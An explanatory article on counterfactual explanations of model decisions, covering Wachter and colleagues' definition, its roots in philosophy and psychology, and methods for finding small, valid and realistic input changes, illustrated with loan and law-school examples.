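# Counterfactual explanations of model decisions in human-centred explainable AI

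## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a computer model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. In the standard example, a bank turns down a loan applicant whose annual income is £30,000 and tells her that she would have received an offer if her income had been £45,000. She learns which fact about her prevented an offer and what value of it would have changed the decision, but not how the bank's software works.

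The model is the program, usually learned from data, that maps an application to a score or a decision. Each item in the application, such as income or age, is a feature. Many models first compute a score, a single number, and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose the bank adds the applicant's income in thousands of pounds to the number of years she has spent in her current job, and lends if the total is 50 or more. (Real lenders' models are far more complicated.) With £30,000 and five years she scores 35. With £45,000 she would score 50 and get the loan. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here every combination of income and years that adds up to 50. A counterfactual is an alternative input that the explanation describes. This refusal has many, such as £45,000 with five years in the job, £43,000 with seven, or £30,000 with twenty.

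### The definition and its three aims

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) put forward the loan example and the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, during a dispute over whether European data protection law grants a right to an explanation. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because the features V had the values (v₁, v₂, …), and that it would have returned score p′ if V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …) and every other feature had stayed the same. V is the set of features that the explanation mentions, v₁ and v₂ are their actual values, and the primes mark the alternative values and the alternative score. In the loan example, V contains only income, v₁ is £30,000, v₁′ is £45,000, p is 35 and p′ is 50. Ideally, the alternative values differ from the actual ones as little as possible.

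The form of a counterfactual explanation comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would stop believing it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to explain why a person S believes p: if q were false, S would not believe p. This means q explains the belief even if it has no bearing on whether p is true. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even if it is a poor reason for it. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation of a model's decision can be correct even if the decision has a poor basis.

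Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explanations, from the point of view of the person whose data the model processes. An explanation should help her understand why the model reached its decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. One sentence may serve all three, depending on the facts. If the applicant earns £46,000 but the bank has recorded £30,000, the explanation helps her find the error and contest the refusal. If the bank's figure is right, the explanation gives her an income to aim for.

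### Why the model can stay closed

Wachter and colleagues argue that none of these aims depends on showing anyone the model's internal logic. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output depends on facts outside the model, which the applicant can recognise. The internals would be hard to convey in any case. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, to predict law students' first-year grades. Even that network had 941 adjustable weights, and large networks have more than ten million, whereas human working memory holds around seven items. Companies also have reasons to keep their models private, such as trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system.

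Computing a counterfactual explanation does not always require access to the model's internals. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers on methods, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) note that the approach can work just by submitting inputs and reading the predictions.

Because a counterfactual explanation is brief, it can leave out useful information. The applicant with the £45,000 target does not learn that her years in the job counted at all, or that two more of them would have lowered the income she needs. A single explanation may even cite only accurate facts that she cannot change, although she could have changed something else. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

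### The closest possible world

The preference for small changes has a philosophical history. Both halves of the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" are false, so checking them against the facts cannot settle whether the whole sentence is true. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed evaluating such sentences in possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. According to Lewis's *Ordering Semantics*, several versions of the theory share the condition that such a sentence is true if its second half holds at every closest world where its first half holds. The kangaroo sentence is therefore true if kangaroos topple over in all the worlds that resemble ours as much as their missing tails permit.

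Wachter and colleagues apply this idea to models. They represent a world as a list of feature values and use a distance formula to measure how close two lists are. One can then easily check whether the statement is true by running the model on the altered application. It is harder to decide which world is closest. A common philosophical example imagines Caesar in command in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if one holds fixed the weapons of the period, but catapults if one holds fixed the weapons he knew. The bank has a similar problem. Fifteen thousand pounds more in income and fifteen more years in the job would each bring the applicant's score to 50, and the model doesn't determine which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues observe that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure distance between worlds, and they leave the choice of measure to the circumstances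 of each case.

Explanations close to this form existed in computing well before 2017. Early expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people, could justify recommending a tax cut by citing high inflation and a trade deficit. Wachter and colleagues point out that this justification converts directly into two counterfactual statements, one for each condition. The nearest forerunner in machine learning is a method that David Martens and Foster Provost published in 2013 for programs that classify documents. It looks for words whose removal would change the classification, for example from "adult" to "not adult" for a web page. The method only deletes words, and Wachter and colleagues judged that it would not extend easily to adding words or to continuous quantities such as income.

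### "Why this rather than that?"

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the questioner had in mind the foil. The foil often goes unspoken. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may wonder why she did not leave it shut, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot would explain either action.

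Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In this example, a beetle has six legs and two eyes, a spider has eight of each, and a fly has six legs and five eyes. If a user asks why a picture was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider", the number of legs can be a sufficient answer. If the user asks why "beetle" rather than "fly", the answer has to be the number of eyes, because both have six legs. The user does not need the complete list of what makes a beetle in either case, which is why Lipton thinks contrastive questions are easier to answer than plain ones. In a supporting experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that Miller reports, people who had to explain why a robot belonged to a category concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories, while people who only had to describe the robots mentioned more features overall.

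In the loan case, the refusal is the fact, the offer is the foil, and the application with £45,000 is the counterfactual. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against conflating contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, with counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change of input that would lead to a different outcome. The distinction blurs in yes-or-no decisions, because there is only one other outcome to reach, but it matters when there are several. For example, the smallest change that stops the program from answering "beetle" might produce "fly", which doesn't help someone who expected a spider.

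According to Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who work on explanation hold that every why-question is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts this and thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrasts anyway. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, argue that people who are merely curious ask plain questions and want an unbroken causal story, and that contrasts come in when something unexpected happens. For refused loans the disagreement may not matter much, since even Van Bouwel and Weber would expect a contrastive question from an applicant who hoped for an offer. Knowing which contrast she has in mind is a harder problem. She may want to know why the bank refused her and accepted a colleague on the same salary, which the figure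 of £45,000 does not explain.

### Which facts people change

The alternative nearest to an input under a distance formula need not be the one a person would think of. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) reviews decades of experiments on how people complete the phrase "if only", and finds that most people change the same few kinds of fact, which psychologists call fault lines. In a story by Kahneman and Tversky, Mr Jones drives home by an unusual route and dies when a truck hits his car. Most readers imagine that he had taken his usual road. If the story has him take the usual road but leave work early, they imagine that he had left on time. Nobody undoes the least likely event, the two vehicles reaching the same spot at the same moment. In another story, a man gets home too late to save his dying wife because he met a traffic jam and stopped for a beer. Readers imagine that he had not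 stopped for the beer, the delay he could control. People also tend to undo actions more than failures to act, and to undo the latest in a series of independent events.

When people imagine how an event might have gone differently, they change something other than the cause they name. For example, people blame Mr Jones's accident on the drunk driver who swerved into him, but when they imagine how it might have gone differently, they picture Mr Jones taking another road home.

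These tendencies disappear when the story itself supplies a different alternative, and whether people live through the events or only read about them can matter just as much. In one experiment, people chose between envelopes containing an easy or a difficult sum and then failed to solve it in time. Those who only read about such an episode imagined a different choice of envelope, but those who had lived through it wished for more time or for pen and paper. A loan applicant lives through her refusal, so she may not think first of what she could have done herself. Still, thinking about a better outcome can be useful. Byrne describes studies in which people who imagined how they might have done better on an anagram task worked longer at later anagrams and solved them better than people who imagined doing worse.

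A distance formula doesn't account for what is exceptional or controllable unless a designer builds that in. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, therefore argues that some counterfactuals help people more than others and that findings about human imagination should guide the choice. In human-centred explainable AI, researchers should design and judge explanations by the needs of the people who receive them. They should also operationalise that principle by turning it into concrete design rules, methods and measurements. In Miller's view, most of the field has instead relied on its own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

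### Neighbouring ideas

Feature attribution gives each feature a weight for its part in one decision. LIME, a well-known method, samples inputs around the case in question and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £40,000 and has three years in the job, for a score of 43. Measured against that average, the refused applicant's income takes 10 points off her score and her years in the job add 2. She learns that her job record helped, which the counterfactual explanation did not show, but she does not learn that she is 15 points short or what would close the gap. Verma and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why" of a decision and only suggest how to get a different one. That is hard to reconcile with the first of the three aims, understanding. Miller's account reduces the conflict, since "why refused rather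 than accepted?" is a why-question, and the income gap is at least a partial answer to it.

Causal counterfactuals are claims about the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock and a window shatters; had she not thrown it, the window would have stayed whole. Judging that claim requires knowing how rocks and windows behave. The bank's statement concerns only the model and holds every other feature fixed, although in real life changing one feature may change others. If the applicant can reach £45,000 only by changing employers, her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 45, and the bank refuses her again. The bank's statement is still true of the model, even though it is false as a prediction about her life. Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat features as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain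 to a lay audience.

Counterfactual fairness, an idea from Matt Kusner and colleagues, is a test that a model's decision passes only if it would stay the same had the person belonged to a different race or sex. The test changes a chosen fact and checks whether the output stays the same, whereas a counterfactual explanation identifies which facts would have to change to produce a different output. Counterfactual explanations can still bear on fairness. In the law-school demonstration, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would bring each of five students to an average predicted grade. Both students whom the data recorded as Black received explanations of the form "if your test score were higher and you were white", which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The explanations for the three white students did not change race, although the same network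 had scored them, so the absence of race from an explanation does not show that race was irrelevant.

### Five properties

Researchers judge a counterfactual by several properties, all of which the example of the refused applicant can illustrate. In this example she is 24, and the form records her age even though the bank's formula ignores it.

Validity is whether the model gives the other output for the alternative input. An income of £45,000 is valid, but £40,000 is invalid because it leaves her at 45 points. Proximity is how close the alternative is to the original input under a chosen distance measure. £45,000 is closer to her present income than £60,000, which would also get her the loan. Sparsity is how few features the alternative changes. Raising her income alone is sparser than combining an income of £43,000 with seven years in the job, although the combination requires a smaller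 rise in pay.

Plausibility is whether the alternative could occur among real cases. An income of £30,000 with twenty years in the job is valid and changes a single feature, but no 24-year-old has held a job for twenty years. Actionability is whether the person could make the change. A plausible alternative may not be actionable. A 22-year-old might well be an ordinary case in the bank's files, but the refused applicant cannot become 22. Verma and colleagues give the similar example of advising a mortgage applicant to lower her age by ten years.

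These properties can conflict. The smallest change that crosses the decision boundary may produce a combination of features absent from the model's training data, while a larger change stays realistic. The importance of each property also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Verma and colleagues recommend that a counterfactual never change a feature such as race, which is sensible when the explanation is meant as advice. If Wachter and colleagues had followed that rule with the law students, the search could have changed only grades and test scores, and the explanations would not have shown the two Black students that race had counted against them.

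## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

A program that produces counterfactual explanations has to search for an alternative that is close to the original application but gets a different decision. Suppose a lender adds half an applicant's income to her savings and approves the loan if the total is at least 25, with all amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores 20, so the lender refuses her. She would be approved if she earned 10 more, saved 5 more, or did some mixture of the two. These changes are easy to work out by hand, but a real model may use dozens of features and have no simple formula, so the search needs a general procedure.

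### From a condition to a penalty

The task is to find the alternative x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) = y′. Here x is the list of the applicant's actual feature values (30 and 5), x′ is the list of alternative values, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the target score, 25. Verma and colleagues start from this form to explain the version that Wachter and colleagues use.

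The condition is awkward for the standard numerical methods of machine learning, which work by making a single quantity smaller. Wachter and colleagues therefore turn the condition into a penalty and minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

over x′. The squared term grows as the score moves away from the target in either direction. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how much a miss costs compared with a change to the application. In the full formula, Wachter and colleagues minimise over x′ while maximising over λ. If the score misses the target at all, a large enough λ makes the expression as large as one likes. Only alternatives that hit the target can then give a minimum, and the distance decides among them, exactly as in the original problem.

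In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. For the applicant above, let d be the sum of the absolute changes and suppose that only her savings change, rising by s. The expression becomes λ(5 − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = 5 − 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.1 the best choice is to change nothing. At λ = 1 her savings rise by 4.5 and her score is 24.5, so she is still refused. At λ = 10 they rise by 4.95. The rise approaches 5 but never reaches it, so it is safer to aim slightly past the threshold and then check the decision. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of penalty methods, whose stopping rule does not guarantee validity. Wachter and colleagues' second demonstration, which used a network that predicts diabetes risk, had a similar small miss. They asked what would give three women a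 risk score of 0.5, and all three explanations ended at 0.51.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Wachter and colleagues use the same kind of method to find x′, but they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change in each feature would change the expression's value, then adjusts every feature slightly to lower that value. The researchers used a standard optimiser called ADAM and found that the choice of optimiser made little difference. The search needs the model's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each feature, and calculating them normally requires access to the model's internals.

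A search that only moves downhill can stop at a local minimum even when a lower one exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting values of x′ and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

### What counts as small

So far d has been the plain sum of absolute changes, which makes 5 more in savings (distance 5) nearer than 10 more in income (distance 10). But £1,000 may be a large step in savings and a small one in income if applicants' savings vary much less than their incomes do. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

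d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum Σ runs over every feature k, and xₖ and x′ₖ are the actual and alternative values of that feature. MADₖ measures how much the feature typically varies among the people in a data set:

MADₖ = medianⱼ |Xⱼₖ − medianₗ(Xₗₖ)|

Xⱼₖ is person j's value for feature k, and j and l each run over everyone in the data set. The MAD is the median distance between people's values for a feature and that feature's median. Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 20, 25, 35, 45 and 60. The median is 35, the distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 25, and so the MAD is 10. If their savings were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the median is 6 and the MAD is 2. Earning 10 more now counts as a distance of 10/10 = 1, and saving 5 more counts as 5/2 = 2.5, so the nearest counterfactual is the one with the higher income.

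The person with savings of 30 shows why Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD to the more usual standard deviation. The standard deviation squares each person's distance from the average, so one extreme value can dominate it. Here it is about 10 for savings and 14 for income, and dividing by those figures would make the savings change nearer again (0.49 against 0.70). If that person had saved 10 instead of 30, the income change would be nearer, so the applicant's explanation would depend on one other person's savings. The MAD of savings is 2 in either case. However, when more than half of the people share the same value of a feature, as often happens with yes-or-no features, its MAD is zero and the designer has to find another weight.

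Squared distance gives another answer, which is to raise income by 2 and savings by 4. Squaring makes the first small step in any feature add almost nothing to the distance and each further step add more, so spreading the change across features keeps the total smallest. With absolute distance, every step in a given feature adds the same amount, so the whole change goes into the feature that gains the most points per unit of distance. This is why Wachter and colleagues expect absolute distance to produce sparse explanations.

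| Distance | Income +10 alone | Savings +5 alone | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 10 | 5 | Savings +5 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by its MAD | 1 | 2.5 | Income +10 |
| Sum of squared changes | 100 | 25 | Income +2 and savings +4 (distance 20) |
| Largest single change | 10 | 5 | Income and savings +3.33 each (distance 3.33) |

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) reports that research on counterfactuals still usually uses distances of this family, often weighted to correct for scale. Each row of the table gives a true statement about the same model and the same refusal. But of two applicants with identical finances, one might look for a better-paid job while the other saves money, only because their lenders' programmers chose different distance formulas.

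### Five law students

The law-school experiment shows how much the distance matters with real data. Wachter and colleagues' network had three inputs: a student's grade average before law school, law school admission test (LSAT) score, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They describe two hidden layers of 20 units each, but the 941 weights they report fit three such layers; two would need only 521. An output of 0 stood for an average first-year grade, which was the target for all five students. Two of the five were already above average, so their explanations describe how they could have done worse.

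With plain squared distance, the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, although the only valid codes were 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues then ran it once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, and kept the closer result. This corrected the race values, but some of the grade averages were impossible. One student needed a grade average of 5.3 and another 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4, and a third needed −1.6. Grade averages span only a few points, whereas these five students' test scores ran from 18.3 to 48. Plain squared distance gives a one-point change in either the same weight, so it counted huge changes in grades as small.

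Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation brought all the grade averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5. Dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) instead left every grade average unchanged.

| | Grade average | LSAT score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared distance | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared distance, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
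| Absolute distance, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The nearest counterfactual changed race for both Black students under all three distances. This is evidence that changing race helped to reach the target, because the change adds to each distance and the nearest counterfactual would otherwise leave it out.

The final explanations did not change race for the three white students, but the network's output depended on race for them too. The earlier search, which could give race fractional values, had changed race for all five students. It moved race towards 1 for the two white students whose predictions had to fall, and down to −1.0 for the one whose prediction had to rise. No student could have such values, but the search would not have produced them if the network had ignored race.

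An explanation can omit a feature that affected the score because a different change was nearer. Suppose the lender with the threshold of 25 also adds 2 points for men. A woman with an income of 30 and savings of 5 still scores 20. A man with the same finances scores 22 and needs to earn 6 more to be approved, while she needs to earn 10 more. If a change of sex counts as a distance of 1, then under MAD scaling "a man who earns 36" is at distance 1.6 and "a woman who earns 40" is at distance 1, so her explanation mentions only income. Submitting her application twice with only the entry for sex changed would test for the effect directly. Wachter and colleagues think that statistical analysis of many decisions is likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

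### Proving that nothing closer exists

Gradient search returns the best point it found, but a closer one may exist. It also has no useful gradient to follow in a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, because the output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Many lenders' data suit tree ensembles, which combine the votes or scores of many such trees. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* that shortcut methods for these models regularly produce counterfactuals that require far more change than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as much. The excess can also vary between applicants, so one may get a near-minimal target while another gets one that is needlessly difficult.

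*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) uses logic instead of gradients. Its method, MACE, translates the whole model into a formula that is true of an input and an output exactly when the model gives that output for that input. For a decision tree, each route from the first question to a decision becomes a clause, such as "income is above 35, savings are above 4, and the decision is to approve", and MACE joins the clauses with "or". It then adds a formula for "the distance from the applicant is at most δ", where δ (delta) is between 0 and 1, and any other conditions, such as that her age must not decrease.

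A satisfiability solver, a general program for deciding whether anything can make a formula true, then either produces an input that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists. MACE uses these answers to narrow down the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If that distance is 0.3, the solver finds a counterfactual within 0.5, proves that there is none within 0.25, finds one within 0.375, and so on, halving the gap each time. Ten rounds locate the smallest distance to within a thousandth. The final counterfactual is valid and at most ε (epsilon) farther away than the true nearest one, where ε is the gap at which the search stops. MACE also proves that no counterfactual exists within a certain distance, which gradient search cannot do.

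MACE needs a complete description of the model, and it can be slow. Karimi and colleagues tested it on three data sets, Adult, Credit and COMPAS, which stand in for decisions about loans and bail. It found a counterfactual for every person, and the distance from the person to the counterfactual was on average 70, 75 and 21 per cent shorter than with the competing methods. The average time per explanation was under half a minute for logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, and under two minutes for trees and forests. For a neural network with only 20 hidden units, the average in the slowest setting was 44,470 seconds, or more than twelve hours.

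Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, made exact search practical for small neural networks. They used mixed-integer programming, which minimises a quantity under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The hidden units in their networks are ReLUs, meaning that each one computes a number z, passes it on if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. Let a be the unit's output, let l and u be lower and upper limits on z, and let s be a switch that is either 0 or 1. Four conditions then describe the unit exactly:

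a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·s,  a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth conditions force a to equal z. If s = 0, the first and third force a to be 0. Once every switch has a value, the network is a linear formula and the nearest counterfactual is easy to find. But with only 20 units, the switches have more than a million possible settings. The solver rules out whole groups of settings that cannot beat the best answer so far, and it can rule out more when l and u are close together. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore search a small region around the applicant first, where these limits are tight, and widen it only if they find nothing. They report that their method runs faster than gradient-based search on networks of the size they considered typical of such decisions.

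That speed does not carry over to every network. Pal and colleagues note that finding the nearest counterfactual for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. They ran exact solvers with a 60-second limit on networks two, four and eight layers deep, and obtained a proven optimum in 3,448 of 5,400 cases. Their own method, DASH, does not prove that its answer is optimal. It uses gradients to estimate where the decision boundary lies, tests batches of candidates on the model itself, and returns only an alternative that passes. Its median search time was 0.061 seconds over a larger set of 9,000 cases. In 83 per cent of the cases where the exact solvers had established the optimum, DASH came within 1 per cent of it.

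Exact answers for tree ensembles have become much quicker to compute. The trees' thresholds cut each feature into intervals, and changing an income within its interval never changes the output. A solver therefore only has to choose among a finite number of boxes, each made of one interval per feature. Khouna and colleagues built such a solver and tested it on random forests of 100 trees that combine numerical scores. The median time to a proven optimum was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set. In their wider tests of exact methods, MACE came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes how to compute the boxes in advance. Each new applicant's explanation then requires only a search for the nearest suitable box, which is fast enough for interactive use.

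A proof of this kind holds only for the distance the designer chose. An exact solver would certify £5,000 more in savings as the smallest change under plain absolute distance, but £10,000 more in income under MAD scaling. Karimi and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a random forest they trained on the Adult data. The nearest counterfactual changed a person's age in 13 per cent of cases when distance meant the number of changed features, in 20 per cent when it meant the sum of the changes, and in 84 per cent when it meant the largest single change.

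### Searching with predictions alone

An outsider, such as a debt adviser helping a refused applicant, may be able to submit applications and see the decisions but not the model. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this situation called Growing Spheres, which works without the model's internals or any data beyond the case in question.

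The program picks random points in a small ball around the applicant and has the model classify each one. If any point gets the other decision, the program halves the ball's radius until none does. It then samples points from thin shells, each just outside the last, until at least one point gets the other decision, and keeps the one closest to the applicant. That point usually differs from the applicant in every feature, so the program restores features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, and stops just before the decision would switch back.

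Growing Spheres always returns an alternative that the model has classified differently, but it can't guarantee that this is the nearest one. For the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5, the first stage ends near the point with 2 more in income and 4 more in savings. Undoing the income change would leave her at about 24 points, too few to change the decision, so the second stage keeps both changes. Laugel and colleagues measure the size of a change as the straight-line distance plus a weight times the number of changed features. With the weight of 1 that they use in their experiments, the size of this change is about 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. Saving 5 more and leaving income alone would have been a smaller change, at 5 + 1 = 6.

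Searching without access to the model's internals takes many predictions. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell and started with a radius of 0.001, which also sets the thickness of the shells. If the decision boundary lay at a distance of 0.1, the search would need about a hundred shells and a million predictions. That is easy to do with a copy of the model but impractical if each prediction requires filling in a web form.

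Laugel and colleagues applied Growing Spheres to a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an online article would get more than 1,400 shares. For an article headed "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", which the forest expected to do poorly, the explanation changed two features. The least popular article that this one referred to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and this article's keywords would have needed a better record. Four-fifths of the explanations in the test set changed nine features or fewer. Random sampling becomes less effective as the number of features grows, because there are more directions to cover. On a large gene-activity data set, Pal and colleagues measured distance as the sum of absolute changes and counted how often each method came within 5 per cent of the shortest distance found by any of the shortcut methods. Growing Spheres did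 so in 29 per cent of cases and DASH in about 71 per cent.

### Fourteen methods side by side

Researchers usually choose their own data, models and measures to test a new method, which makes published results hard to compare. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) adds that even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that change different features. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues published a benchmark in *CEL* (July 2026) that compares 14 methods using the same 18 data sets, models and measures. It includes Wachter and colleagues' method but not MACE or Growing Spheres.

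No method was best overall. Wachter and colleagues' method and CADEX, another gradient search, gave close counterfactuals. DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features. DiCE extends Wachter and colleagues' objective to return several different alternatives, and CEGP steers the search towards typical examples of the desired outcome. Run times ranged from under a second for Wachter and colleagues' method to more than 470 seconds for CEGP. When the task was to raise a predicted quantity by a set amount, Wachter and colleagues' method was about as accurate as the only other method tested, gave more realistic alternatives, and took roughly a ninth of the time.

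Furman and colleagues measure proximity by straight-line distance for numerical features, after rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1. A method that minimises a different distance can therefore score badly on proximity even when it has found the closest counterfactual by its own measure.

The benchmark also shows that searching only for closeness, as CADEX and Wachter and colleagues' method do, can produce counterfactuals in regions where the data contain few real cases. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which first learn what typical data look like, produced alternatives that fitted the data better and almost always changed the model's output, but these were farther from the original input than CADEX's.

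## Keeping the alternative realistic

A search for the nearest counterfactual can fail badly with images. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits. They took an image of a 9 that it classified correctly and used Wachter and colleagues' method to find a nearby image that it would classify as a 7. The network classified the new image as a 7 with high confidence, but the image was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. It was an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer.

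Images allow this because they have so many features. Each digit image has 784 pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the total by 7.84, although nobody would notice the difference. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe real images as filling only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A search that puts too much weight on closeness can therefore cross the decision boundary by leaving the sheet.

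The statement "if these pixels had been slightly different, the network would have read a 7" is true and has the form of a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in the meaning of the features that change. An applicant knows what £15,000 more in income means, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing to her. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) thinks there are formal differences too. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual explanation may describe an input that the model classifies correctly, and that input may be farther from the original.

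The problem is milder in tables of personal data. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out that models tend to be less reliable in regions with few real cases. If a borrower's nearest counterfactual lies in such a region, the model has little evidence for approving people who match it, so she might reach it, get the loan and then default.

### Borrowing from real cases

The simplest way to get a plausible alternative is to use a real case that received the other decision. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) compares this approach with others, using the closest case in the training data that had the desired output. The approach always succeeded on four data sets. It succeeded 91 per cent of the time on the fifth, the Adult census data, because some people had no match that also met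 conditions such as keeping race and sex the same.

Explanations based on real people are rarely sparse, because people usually differ in many ways. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) define a good counterfactual as one that differs from the original case in at most two features. In nearly all of the 20 data sets they examined, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs of cases with different outcomes met this definition.

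Their method reuses the few good pairs that exist. One of their examples is an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The stored cases include a man of 80 kg who drank six units in one hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit, and another who differed only in taking an hour and a half and was under it. Suppose a man of 85 kg now drinks six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. The program finds the stored pair most relevant to him, changes his drinking time to the hour and a half from the under-limit case, keeps his other values, and runs the model again. If the model still predicts that he is over the limit, the program tries the drinking times of other under-limit cases, starting with the most similar, until the prediction changes. The method fails if none of them changes it.

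Keane and Smyth tested the method on five data sets. On average, only about 11 per cent of cases had a good counterfactual among the stored cases, even when nearly equal values counted as equal. Copying from the most similar pair raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual to just over 40 per cent, and trying further cases raised it to just under 94 per cent. The counterfactuals produced this way were on average 10 to 20 per cent farther from the original case than the good counterfactuals already in the data.

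Each value in such an alternative comes from a real case, but the combination may still be impossible, as with the 24-year-old who has twenty years in her job. Starting from the most similar pair makes impossible combinations less likely, but the method doesn't check for them.

### Paths through crowded regions

Poyiadzi and colleagues' method, FACE, also returns a real case, but it requires a path of other real cases leading there. The program treats each past case as a point and links any two points that lie within a chosen distance of each other. In their experiments, a link between cases xᵢ and xⱼ costs

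wᵢⱼ = −log p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two cases and p̂ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how densely the data fill the point halfway between them. At a density of 0.5, −log p̂ is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. A step through the sparse region therefore costs more than six times as much as an equally long step through the dense one.

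The user can delete links that represent impossible changes, such as a fall in age. The program then lists every case in a dense enough region that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence. A standard algorithm finds the shortest path to one of them, and the program outputs that case along with the cases on the path. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied FACE to an image of a handwritten 0 and asked for an 8, the path ran through a series of differently shaped zeros before reaching an 8.

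FACE can select a more distant case over a closer one if the closer one lies across an empty region. But its results depend heavily on its settings. In tests on artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual and loose settings produced poor ones. FACE can also take a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one implementation stores a value for every pair of cases, which would mean more than a billion values for the 32,561 people in the Adult data, so the researchers used only a sample. Each point on a FACE path is also a different person, so the path shows that people exist at every stage, but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next.

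### Searching a compressed space

Real cases are less useful for photographs, since no stored photograph shows the same person with a different expression. Many methods therefore use a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new ones. In one common type, the variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. Because the decoder has learned from real images, most small changes to a code produce another realistic image.

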